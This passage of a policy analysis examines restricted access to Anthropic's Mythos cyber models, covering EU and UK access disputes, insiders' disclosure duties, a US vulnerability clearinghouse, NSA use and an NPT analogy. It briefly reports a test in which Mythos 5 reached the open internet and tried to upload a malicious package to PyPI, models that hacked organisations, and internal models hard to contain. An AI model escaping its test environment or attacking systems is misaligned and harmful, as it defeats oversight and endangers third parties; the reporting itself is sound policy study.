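Researchers and regulators without access to a model lose the ability to check what its developer tells them. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examines the technical report that Anthropic published with the two models. CAISS, a research centre at the Norwegian institute Simula, compared the report with earlier system cards and judged how transparent and verifiable it was, but did not test the models themselves. Reviewers who work this way can notice that a result is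 missing, but can't easily tell whether a reported result is wrong.

Patches don't help with this either, since they show only that a model can find flaws. Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic to disclose, in September, that a badly configured test had let Mythos 5 reach the open internet, where it tried to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software.

Dependence on a foreign supplier is a problem for insiders too. The US directive of 12 June showed that the US government could cut off a foreign organisation overnight. The organisation's existing patches would still work, but it would have to find new flaws without the model. A foreign insider that had reorganised its security work around Mythos could be worse off than an outsider that had never used it.

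### ENISA and the UK institute

No EU body had access to Mythos in April. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) states that AISI was the only organisation outside the United States in the first group given access. After weeks of talks, Anthropic met ENISA in San Francisco in late May and offered it access. The European Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June, but the terms were still open. According to Info.sk, one sensitive question was what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return.

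The June directive interrupted the process, though accounts differ on whether ENISA already had the model. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026) states that Anthropic gave the agency access at the start of June, and Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that the agency then lost it. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes only an offer, followed by months of wrangling over the type and scope of access.

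Some of Anthropic's earlier partners could keep using Mythos Preview after the directive. Constantin names Cisco and Dragos, which protects industrial systems, and observes that the export rule rather than merit determined who kept access. Both companies are American, so their nationality may have mattered as much as being early partners.

The European Commission responded that such measures must not discriminate against partners, Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* reports. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, raised the matter with the Trump administration and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained unresolved even after the US government lifted the ban.

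On 10 September, more than three months after the offer, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, and the Commission said that ENISA would not get it. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) links ENISA's access to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. That article requires developers to do things such as assess the risks of their models, but does not oblige them to give a cybersecurity agency access. The Commission attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic.

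AISI started from a much better position, having tested the original Mythos and published its results in April. But according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that the institute did not get to test before release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model.

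Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, citing the *Financial Times*, adds that some British officials suspected Washington had asked Anthropic to refuse Britain access, but nobody has confirmed this. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as soon as possible. The British Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

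The restriction on Mythos 5.1 applied to direct use. Anthropic said it also used the model to scan code for Enterprise customers. A British company might therefore have received patches from a model that British government testers could not examine.

A similar problem arose on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* cites Politico's report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official called this the policy for every new frontier model. Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The policy may therefore make foreign testers wait for US authorities rather than exclude them, but the delay still matters if it lasts until after the release.

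AISI's exclusion from the Mythos line ended with the next version, Mythos 5.2. It was one of three outside bodies that tested the underlying model before its release on 9 November. It is unclear whether ENISA has 5.2. If it still has only Mythos 5, it is two versions behind, which is a real handicap. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that 5.2 had achieved roughly twice as much as 5.1 in searches for flaws in Firefox.

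Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, saw the refusal of Mythos 5.1 as only the beginning. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes him as saying that any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". AISI's return in November makes a steady decline look less likely, but it gives the institute no right to the next model, and McBride doubts that Britain can plan on having it.

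### Lower- and middle-income countries

Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* notes that some of the countries in Glasswing's June expansion had close ties to the United States. Countries without such ties, or without a large software industry, had less to offer a company looking for widely used code. Anthropic said it intended to extend the project's geographical reach much further.

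In *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma*, published in Modern Diplomacy, the Indonesian analyst Tuhu Nugraha describes two disadvantages for poorer countries. They have less time and information to prepare, because a few institutions elsewhere do the early testing. They also have little say in what counts as harm or how much risk is acceptable, so they receive systems based on other people's assumptions. He expects some of these countries to suffer the consequences early because their public institutions and digital systems are less resilient.

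Nugraha first proposes that countries like Indonesia prepare through limited testing partnerships and emergency exercises in sectors such as finance, energy and digital identity. This is sensible because much of it requires no access to Mythos. A government can rehearse the failure of its identity system without knowing which model an attacker will use. If the government built that system for its own use, organisations with early access are also unlikely to repair it.

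He also wants a Digital Non-Aligned Movement, named after the group of states that sided with neither superpower in the Cold War. Its members would bargain together and run a shared early-warning system. But countries without access to the newest models have little early information to share, so at least one member would need access, or a testing body such as AISI would have to pass on its findings.

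India has tried to give such countries a stronger voice. In February 2026 it held the AI Impact Summit, which drew delegations from more than 100 countries. Nugraha sees the summit as a sign that the Global South may begin to act collectively on AI. However, the summit gave participants no say in who would get access to Mythos two months later.

A July column in the Indian newspaper Business Standard treats the June directive as evidence that access to AI is already an economic security problem. It points out that Washington's approach works only under "fairly stringent assumptions": officials can assess a model's dangers quickly, AI companies comply, the technology does not leak and nobody copies it. The release of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 a month later supports the column's doubts about how long a restriction can last.

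India and Indonesia are large countries that AI companies would like as markets. Smaller and poorer states have less to bargain with and may lack the staff to install the patches that insiders produce.

### Will exclusion become normal?

In May, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Cut Off* that Mythos was an early case of a lasting change. He expects security, the cost of computing and the US government's own interests to limit who can use the best models.

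The security pressure comes from distillation as well as misuse. Distillation means training a rival model on another model's answers, which lets competitors catch up without paying for the original research. Leicht expects developers to respond with stricter identity checks and conditions that depend on a customer's country. He also points out that another copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, whereas every additional user of an AI model takes up scarce chips, so being a large market gives a country less bargaining power than it had with software companies such as Microsoft. He expects that once US officials control access for security reasons, they will also use it as leverage in trade and diplomacy.

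Together, these pressures would create a queue for access to each new model. US security agencies would come first, then American defenders and perhaps a few foreign ones, then companies that pass strict checks. Others, including start-ups without lawyers and lobbyists, would mostly get limited products built on the model. By the time they could use the model freely, access to the next generation would already be restricted in the same way.

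Events since May fit the political part of this forecast quite well. The White House asked for first use of the September models, and Anthropic's August scheme for business customers is a limited product of the kind Leicht described. The economic part looks weaker so far. Leicht wrote that a second Mythos would cost more than the first, but Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. The saving could be smaller if the newer model uses more tokens for the same task, but the price is not a sign of growing scarcity.

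### What excluded states can do

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have* (2026) considers the options for middle powers, meaning states with some influence but no AI industry comparable to that of the United States or China. One option is alignment, in which a country offers an American or Chinese company energy, public data or preferential treatment in return for access. The think tank sees some merit in this because the next leap in cyber ability will probably come from one of those two countries. But it warns that alignment does not guarantee access to the newest models in a crisis.

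Chatham House favours coordination between middle powers, which already share information through a loose network that includes the EU, the UK, Kenya and Japan. The network could send response teams across borders and exchange information on threats. As a bloc, its members could appeal to the interest they share with AI companies in customers' trust and a stable digital economy. Chatham House also suggests that Switzerland, Singapore or the UK could host private channels for emergencies.

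Leicht is more hopeful about a bargain over infrastructure, and proposes that US allies offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for contracts that guarantee access to the best models. A company that broke its contract would lose power to an expensive data centre. The US government would anger American investors if it ordered a company to break its contract.

The contracts in this plan would not have kept a foreign data centre supplied after the June directive, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and cut off paying customers everywhere. They might make officials hesitate before issuing such an order, or withdraw it sooner, but they would do less for a country under attack in the weeks before the order was withdrawn.

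The EU's experience shows that bargaining can be slow even for a bloc of 27 countries. It also shows the value of having more than one supplier, since ENISA already had OpenAI's most advanced models while it was negotiating with Anthropic. On 1 December, several EU ministers called for more international cooperation on AI safety. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that Hungary had proposed compulsory independent evaluators inside the leading AI companies. If these evaluators could report to foreign governments, those governments would have a way to check developers' claims without the model being sent abroad.

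Building a national or European model would reduce dependence, and Virkkunen wants the EU to develop its own capabilities. The obstacle is that such efforts are far behind the leaders. Business Standard calls the French company Mistral Europe's front-runner but says it had lost a great deal of ground by July. Leicht doubts that middle powers can build leading models now, though he wants them to keep some ability to build as a fallback.

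Businesses that used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair their own code found that a weaker model can still be useful. A European model at that level could help a hospital repair its code, but it would not reveal what attackers with a stronger model could do.

Chinese open-weight models are available sooner and are free to download. A government that runs GLM-5.3 on its own computers can test it freely, keep its findings to itself and continue using it whatever the Chinese or US government decides. But attackers have the same files, so these models give defenders no head start.

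Future models may also be harder to get. In July, Business Standard relayed reports that China's Ministry of Commerce had met technology companies to examine possible export bans on their best models. Legal scholars had also discussed a law that might let Beijing restrict the most advanced systems to domestic release or keep them from the public entirely. Zhipu still released GLM-5.3 in August. If Beijing imposes limits, countries can keep the models they have already downloaded, but those will become less useful as attackers get better ones.

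### Worse off or wronged?

Developers have created a capability that makes attacks on outsiders easier. The outsiders did not build it, and nobody asked for their consent. This gives them a more serious complaint than merely being worse off than others, which can happen without anyone having wronged them. A company that cannot afford a good security team, for example, has no complaint against one that can.

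Some of the harm has come directly from the models. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked three organisations, and OpenAI later disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Organisations harmed this way have a claim against the developer whether or not restricted access is fair.

Defenders of restriction can answer that open release would have been worse for the larger group who face only a higher risk. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that giving the model to anyone with a credit card would have supplied attackers with unknown flaws in nearly all software. The worked example supports this answer for outsiders who share much of their software with insiders, but not for those who share none.

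This answer justifies restricting the model once it exists, but the complaint is also about creating it. Suppose a company stores explosives beside a village. Locking them up is much better than handing them out, but the villagers can still ask why the company put them there and why it gave no warning.

Anthropic could reply that other companies would soon have built a similar model anyway. The rapid arrival of GLM-5.3 supports this, and it means outsiders would have faced much of the risk even without Anthropic. But if every developer could excuse itself by pointing to the others, none would be accountable for a danger they had created together. Leading developers may also speed up their rivals. Anthropic says that rivals train models on Claude's answers on an industrial scale, which can reproduce Claude's abilities without its misuse filters.

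Imposing a risk on people without their consent is not always unfair. Most people accept that drivers endanger pedestrians without asking each of them. Pedestrians also benefit from traffic, drivers must take care and carry insurance, and both groups can vote for those who make the rules. Outsiders likewise benefit from insiders' patches, and Anthropic has taken considerable care with Mythos. But an Indonesian bank has no vote in the United States and no agreed way to claim compensation if the risk leads to a loss.

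Whether outsiders are wronged depends on what the gatekeeper withholds and why. Refusing the model to an organisation that would probably leak it does not wrong that organisation, because giving it access would endanger everyone else. Withholding warnings and test results is harder to justify, because they can often help defenders without giving attackers a new tool, and the people who created the danger are best placed to provide them.

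AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 is also hard to justify on the public evidence. The institute had tested earlier versions, and neither Anthropic nor the US government has publicly explained why it could not be trusted with this one. A senior US official justified the White House's request to test the September models first by saying "they're American companies". American ownership may explain why Washington has the power to decide, but it doesn't justify leaving a British hospital at greater risk of attack without a warning from its own government's testers.

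## The duties and time limits attached to early access

A hospital that can't use a cyber-capable model depends on what insiders, those with early access, do for it. Insiders got the model first so that they could protect others as well as themselves, and one that keeps every benefit for itself removes the reason for giving it early access. An insider is like a trustee, who controls other people's money but may use it only for their good. Insiders also benefit from the exclusion of others, because a model in few hands is less likely to leak before they finish their repairs, so they owe outsiders something in return even without a signed agreement.

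### What insiders owe

The oldest of these duties is to report a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, which CEPA, a US think tank, calls responsible disclosure. An insider that finds flaws in its own products has to fix them itself, which can be harder. According to a company document that ProPublica describes, Microsoft had used Mythos to find hundreds of bugs that it rated critical or important in products such as Microsoft 365 and Teams, but had not patched most of them by mid-May. The search itself did users no harm, because the bugs already existed, but it left Microsoft with a list of weaknesses in software that much of the world uses. Each week of delay gave someone else time to steal the list or find the same bugs.

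Insiders should also warn people at risk, particularly when no patch exists or users can't install one. The warning doesn't have to explain the flaw. A hospital, for example, can adopt newer encryption standards without understanding the mathematics. When the NSA recommended the newer standards in December, it left out the weaknesses that had prompted the advice, but Cloudflare still moved its own deadline for the change from 2029 to 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*.

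Breaking into computers is already a crime, so a duty not to exploit the flaws matters mainly in less clear cases, such as a company that tests a supplier's software without permission or a government agency whose job includes breaking into foreign systems.

Monitoring lets a gatekeeper check whether insiders keep to these duties. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can record each request and look for scans of software that the insider has no right to test. The records also reveal security weaknesses in the insider's software, so the developer has to limit who reads the records and how long it keeps them.

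Someone also has to check the developer. After three incidents involving its models, Anthropic assured Representative Greg Casar that the protections on its public products would have prevented them. Casar replied that, while the company withheld the logs, this was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate."

The last duty is to gain no unfair market advantage. Some advantage is unavoidable, since a bank that repairs its systems first is safer than its rivals for a while. An advantage becomes unfair when it depends on keeping others exposed. For example, a security firm might find a flaw in a competitor's product and tell its own customers instead of the competitor, or hold back a warning until it has something to sell. Investment banks separate the staff who advise on mergers from those who trade shares, and insiders could similarly separate the staff who handle findings from those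 who sell products.

### The dispute over Glasswing's secrecy terms

In Glasswing's first weeks, partners' agreements required them to keep their findings inside the programme. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* explains that JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, so smaller banks that ran the same software depended on what it could share.

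On 18 May, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, released a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking the company to cancel the restriction (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *RELEASE*, 2026). Gottheimer argued that a large hospital or utility with Mythos should be free, with appropriate vetting, to warn smaller ones that rely on similar software. He wanted OpenAI to give members of its own programme the same freedom.

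Anthropic had already begun to loosen the terms the week before, when it started telling partners that they could generally disclose their membership and share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. According to Gizmodo, *The Wall Street Journal* reported the change on the day Gottheimer released his letter. The order of events suggests that the letter was at most one of several pressures, though Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to it.

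The two sides also disagreed about what the old terms were, though the answer hardly mattered to a small bank waiting for a warning. Gottheimer objected to a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic replied that there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, and that partners had asked for the confidentiality clauses in their contracts.

Quartz (2026) reports that the partners worried about exposing sensitive findings and about becoming targets if attackers learned that they belonged to the programme. These worries were sensible, and they justify hiding a partner's name and the flaws in its own systems. But they don't justify silence about a flaw in a product that thousands of other organisations run, at least once the product's maker knows about it.

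Under the new terms, JPMorganChase may warn a small bank but does not have to, and the small bank has no ground for complaint if it is not warned. A duty to warn would require rules about who is told what, because every recipient might leak. If each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking per month, the same invented odds as before, telling 50 organisations carries a 5% risk of a leak in the first month and telling 1,000 carries a 63% risk. Sending 1,000 banks a full technical description is therefore close to publishing it. Advice to disconnect a product until a patch arrives is much less useful to attackers, so insiders can send it to far more people.

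Regulators can reach outsiders without relying on insiders. Three days before Gottheimer released his letter, British financial authorities publicly told firms to take "active steps" against the cyber risks of the newest models. According to American Banker, no US financial regulator had done anything comparable.

### The government's clearinghouse

A central office could decide whom to warn and spare maintainers duplicate reports. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the national cyber director. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to prevent duplicate scanning, confirm flaws, rank them by urgency and help distribute patches.

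The White House (2026) announced the result, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, in July. It said the clearinghouse had already begun to take in and rank reports, but gave no figures. Software analyses and ranks the reports on a platform that Carnegie Mellon University runs. The university's coordination centre, CERT/CC, can then arrange disclosure to the makers of the affected programs.

Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that a month after the launch, it was still unclear how much the programme would achieve. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, told the site that a clearinghouse that confirmed reports and removed duplicates would be valuable. But she thought CERT/CC had too few analysts, so reports might wait weeks or months. She also warned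 that a single store of unpatched flaws would attract every capable attacker. Alex Stamos, Corridor's security chief, saw no need for the government to step in and would rather see CISA's lost staff and partnerships restored.

Ranking flaws centrally has limits too. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris argues that a hospital, a bank and a federal agency need to patch flaws in different orders, because the same flaw threatens each differently. The clearinghouse can still tell all three that the flaw exists and what they can do about it. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, considers sharing this information an important role for government.

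Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate. A 2015 law protects them from some lawsuits and penalties when they share information about cyber threats. In early September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, warned that the law would expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed it. The alert advised companies to seek protection in contracts as well. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the government did not name the participating companies at the launch, although Anthropic said it would join.

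The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, rejects the whole design. It fears the government will use the clearinghouse to inspect companies' private algorithms, and it prefers decentralised disclosure under shared norms, with Glasswing as the model. Glasswing is an awkward example, because a month earlier its contracts had kept findings from the people who needed them. The group's fear of government is better founded, because one of the agencies behind Gold Eagle also uses unpatched flaws.

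### When the same agency patches and spies

The NSA protects American computers and breaks into foreign ones. If its staff find a flaw in Windows and tell Microsoft, every user gets a patch, including the foreign ministry whose messages the agency wants to read. If they keep the flaw secret, the agency can read the messages, but American hospitals stay exposed to anyone else who finds it.

US officials weigh such interests in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where they decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Fortune (2016) reports that the researcher Jason Healey estimated in 2016 that the NSA was keeping dozens of exploitable flaws, while many in his audience assumed it had hundreds or thousands. Even one flaw can lead to great damage. The NSA used a Windows flaw for its own operations until someone stole its exploit. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but two months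 later attackers used the exploit to spread the WannaCry worm, which disrupted hospitals across Britain.

Cyber-capable models have sharpened the conflict. In April the NSA was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's software, but it was unclear whether the agency also used the model for attacks, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. By June the *Financial Times* had reported that it did, and that about half a dozen Anthropic staff were working inside the agency to help, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. If this is right, the NSA used Mythos for attacks, while other institutions had received it to build defences, as Semafor notes.

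Espionage can also protect the public, for instance by revealing planned attacks, and hostile states will use similar models. These reasons may justify letting an intelligence agency use Mythos offensively, but not giving it so much control over everyone else's access. The NSA's director decides which models the June order covers, and the agency could exploit flaws in those models during the government's early preview, before any private defender has had a chance to look for them.

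The clearinghouse could also give the agency flaws that other people discovered, since the order does not forbid the agency to use reported flaws. Since 2021, China has required companies to report new flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, and Western researchers suspect that Chinese spies benefit from the reports. Gold Eagle is voluntary, but a foreign software maker may have the same suspicion about it.

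Better models should weaken the case for keeping flaws secret. If the NSA can find a flaw easily, a rival state with a comparable model can probably find it soon as well, which makes the secret less useful and the danger to the public greater. The agency can also find a replacement more easily after disclosing a flaw. December's encryption warning is encouraging because an agency whose work includes breaking codes told the public to adopt stronger ones, and did so sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei. Gold Eagle would benefit from a rule that every reported flaw goes to the maker of the affected product within a few days, and that no agency may use it in the meantime.

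### Meltdown and Spectre

The computer industry had already tried giving a few companies a secret head start. To save time, modern processors predict which instructions a program will need next and run them in advance. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its fast temporary memory. Meltdown and Spectre, two groups of flaws that became public in January 2018, let an attacker use these traces to read protected data, such as another customer's passwords on a shared cloud computer. Meltdown mainly affected Intel's chips, and Spectre affected almost every modern processor.

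Google's researchers told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm about security flaws in their processors in June 2017. Over the following months, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and some Linux developers, whose help the chipmakers needed, also learned of the flaws. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed that they were making unusual changes in a hurry. The press had much of the story by 2 January, and the companies published on 3 January.

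By then the largest cloud companies had protected most of their machines. Several smaller ones learned of the flaws along with the public, and some set up a shared chat channel to work out what to do. OpenBSD's developers had received no warning either, and the project's founder, Theo de Raadt, complained that only the biggest companies had. The US government's computer emergency team also found out from public reports. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had told some customers earlier, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. Intel later explained to Congress that it had seen no sign of attackers using the flaws.

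The chipmakers had told those whose help they needed about the flaws. That rule is workable for making patches, but it is a poor way to decide who deserves protection, because a small cloud company's customers were in as much danger as Amazon's. Secrecy also left fewer people to test the patches. Some of Intel's first updates made computers restart unexpectedly, and in late January the company told customers to stop installing them.

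Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, sold a large part of his shares in November 2017, while the flaws were still secret, which raised the question of whether he had used that knowledge for private gain. Intel said the sale was unrelated and followed a prearranged plan. Banning people who know of a major secret flaw from making such sales would have prevented the question from arising.

Afterwards, Intel created a new security group and opened its bug bounty to all researchers. In 2019 the Linux developers adopted a written procedure for secret hardware flaws, in which a small team receives the report and can bring in the specialists it needs. This made later repairs more orderly, but it gave smaller cloud companies no right to early notice. Organisations that had received early notice designed most of the changes, which mainly solved those organisations' own problems.

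### Four ways to end a restriction

Unlike the secrecy around Meltdown and Spectre, the restriction on Mythos had no planned end date that outsiders could see. iXBT's *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic first planned to release the model in February 2026, and delayed wide access by four months to build protections against misuse. This fits the release of the filtered version in June. But in April Anthropic had told the public only that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, so a hospital could not have known that it faced a delay of months.

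A restriction could end after a fixed period, when misuse filters work, when rivals have equal capability, or when an outside body decides to end it. The table applies each rule to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, with 90 days as the fixed period.

| Rule | When the restriction would have ended | Who controls the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 6 July 2026 | Nobody, once the gatekeeper has set the date |
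| Working misuse filters | 9 June 2026, but only for the filtered version | The developer |
| Rivals with equal capability | Between May and August 2026, or later, depending on the rival and the test | Rival developers |
| Outside review | Unknown, since no such body existed | The reviewers |

A fixed date encourages insiders to repair flaws quickly, because they can't gain time by working slowly, and it lets outsiders plan. The 90-day convention for disclosing flaws works this way. But the date stays the same however much danger remains. In the worked example, 51% of insiders' flaws would still be unrepaired after 90 days, or 85% at the slower rate of repair. If the model were released to everyone on that date, attackers would get it with most of the flaws unrepaired, and would know the day in advance.

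Tying release to filters gives the developer a strong reason to build good ones, since it can't sell the model widely until they work. It may also tempt the developer to declare success too early, and Anthropic's change of position between 2 and 9 June shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether the filters are ready. The rule also gives insiders no reason to patch faster. Good filters end the restriction for ordinary users, but defenders who need the blocked functions may wait indefinitely for a filter that can tell them from attackers.

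Ending the restriction when rivals catch up fits the purpose of a head start and rewards developers for watching the competition honestly, but it comes too late for outsiders. In the worked example, they need a month to set up. If they get the model only when attackers do, they face the first month of attacks with every flaw in their own software still unfixed. The gatekeeper would have to forecast when rivals will catch up and admit outsiders before then.

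It would also have to define catching up. If an open-weight model that was weaker on some tests were enough, the least careful developer could end the restriction for everyone by releasing one. Aspen Digital reports that a researcher has already used one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3, to find new vulnerabilities.

An outside body could weigh how many flaws remain open, how well the filters hold and how close rivals are. Developers would have to produce this evidence to get permission. But the reviewers would depend on the developer for much of their information, and they might be too cautious, because the public will blame them for an attack that follows a release but will rarely notice one that wider access would have prevented. They can also prolong a restriction by being slow to decide.

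The best arrangement probably combines a fixed date with outside review. Access would widen on that date, first to vetted defenders and later to the public, unless reviewers published reasons for a time-limited extension. Access would therefore widen if nobody acted, and a gatekeeper that wanted more time would have to justify it. If a comparable open-weight model appeared before the date, vetted defenders would get access immediately.

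### When the developer is the only insider

All four rules assume that the developer will eventually share the model with somebody. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models of this kind for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

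A developer that kept the model to itself could use it to secure its own systems and build its next product, while power companies and hospitals would get neither the model nor repairs from partners who had it. If the model could find a serious flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital would benefit only if the developer decided to look and then told someone. Thieves could still steal the model, or a dishonest employee could leak it, and defenders would then have had no time to prepare for attackers who used it.

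A time limit that starts with the first release to partners would never start for a model that the developer doesn't plan to release to partners. The government's preview under the June order has a similar gap, because its timing depends on a planned release to other partners.

Secrecy may still be the right choice. If a developer can't reliably control a model, giving it to 200 organisations would make matters worse. The duties should therefore start when tests reveal the dangerous capability, whether or not the developer shares the model. Without letting anyone else run it, the developer could report the flaws it finds, let outside inspectors examine how it uses the model, and warn governments what attackers may soon be able to do.

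### Concentrated power and irreversible release

Even a well-run restriction leaves a few organisations in control of a tool that everyone needs. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that gated releases and export controls concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. It also argues that they divert money and attention from resilience, meaning better patching and systems that withstand attacks whichever model the attacker uses. While the US government was tightening control over models, it proposed cutting the budget of CISA, its cybersecurity agency, by $700 million for 2027.

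One of Stimson's examples shows how easily a developer can use such power unnoticed. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the filter against copying the model's abilities was the only one that switched users to a weaker model without telling them. AI researchers objected that this misled users. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June.

Stimson overstates the government's role when it describes the clearinghouse as a body that screens new models for up to 30 days. The order sets up the clearinghouse for software flaws and deals with access to new models separately. Stimson's claim about resources is only partly convincing, since restriction and resilience can support each other. Glasswing came with money for open-source security, and the June order directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including advanced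 models where appropriate. Stimson is right that the order's measures are vague. The time gained by restricting access is useful only if someone uses it to make repairs, so the budget cut is a mistake whether or not one supports restriction.

Stimson concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind. But it objects to making such restrictions the normal way to handle powerful models, because less well-meaning companies could later use the precedent to control who gets AI and what answers they receive.

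Supporters of restriction can reply that waiting too long is easier to correct than releasing a model too early. A gatekeeper can widen access later, but a developer can never take back a model's files once it has released them. This is a good reason to start with restricted access when nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is.

The reply is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's own computers, because the developer can withdraw it. Anthropic withdrew Fable from all its users within hours in June, though a withdrawal can't take back exploits that attackers have already written. Waiting isn't always reversible either. A hospital whose patient records leak during the delay can't make them secret again, and companies and officials who have grown used to deciding who gets access may not want to give up that power.

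## How the NPT justifies two classes of states

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is an openly unequal restriction on a dangerous technology. It forbids nuclear weapons to all of its 191 members except the five that tested them first. Most of the world's governments have therefore agreed to the inferior position, and many have complained about it ever since.

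### How the treaty divides states

Article IX(3) of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines the upper class, nuclear-weapon states, as those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union (later succeeded by Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China, which had tested its first bomb only in October 1964. Any other state that joins is a non-nuclear-weapon state, regardless of how advanced its nuclear industry is, how it is governed, how it has acted in war or what threats it faces.

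The two classes have different duties. Under Article I, the five may not give nuclear weapons or control over them to anyone, or help a non-nuclear state get them. Under Article II, non-nuclear states may not make nuclear weapons, accept them or seek help in making them. The five kept their own weapons, but they did give something up. Weiss (2010), in *India and the NPT*, recounts how the United States dropped its plan for a nuclear force shared with European allies in return for Soviet support for the treaty.

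Article III requires only non-nuclear states to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounts that check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses to bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies them to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. The five nuclear states have voluntarily accepted some inspections, but only at a tiny fraction of their sites, according to the political scientist Tannenwald in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*.

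NPT inspections check whether a state is secretly building its first bomb, so there is little reason to require them of a state that already has hundreds. But inspections cost money and can expose commercial secrets, so a German nuclear company bears a burden that its American competitor mostly avoids. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, put all their members under the same ban.

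Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states. Each of the five can therefore veto a change to the cut-off date. A state can't gain nuclear-weapon status under the treaty through good conduct or by building a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never signed the treaty, and North Korea, which has announced its withdrawal, all have nuclear weapons but don't have that status.

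### The argument for unequal possession

A defence of this arrangement needs four premises:

1. Each additional nuclear-armed state makes nuclear war or a nuclear accident more likely.
2. Everyone shares that danger, including people in states that had no say in creating it.
3. A world where every state may have the bomb is worse for all of them than one where only a few have it.
4. Nobody can get the present owners to give up their weapons all at once.

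If all four are true, states have good reason to accept a rule that stops the spread of nuclear weapons, even though it lets a few states keep theirs.

The treaty's preamble asserts the first premise, and an example with invented numbers shows why it matters. Suppose each nuclear-armed state has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of launching a weapon by accident or without proper authority. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such launch is 22% with five nuclear-armed states, 36% with nine and 71% with 25. These figures exclude deliberate wars. The number of pairs of states that could fight each other also rises, from 10 with five states to 300 with 25, though most of those pairs would have no quarrel.

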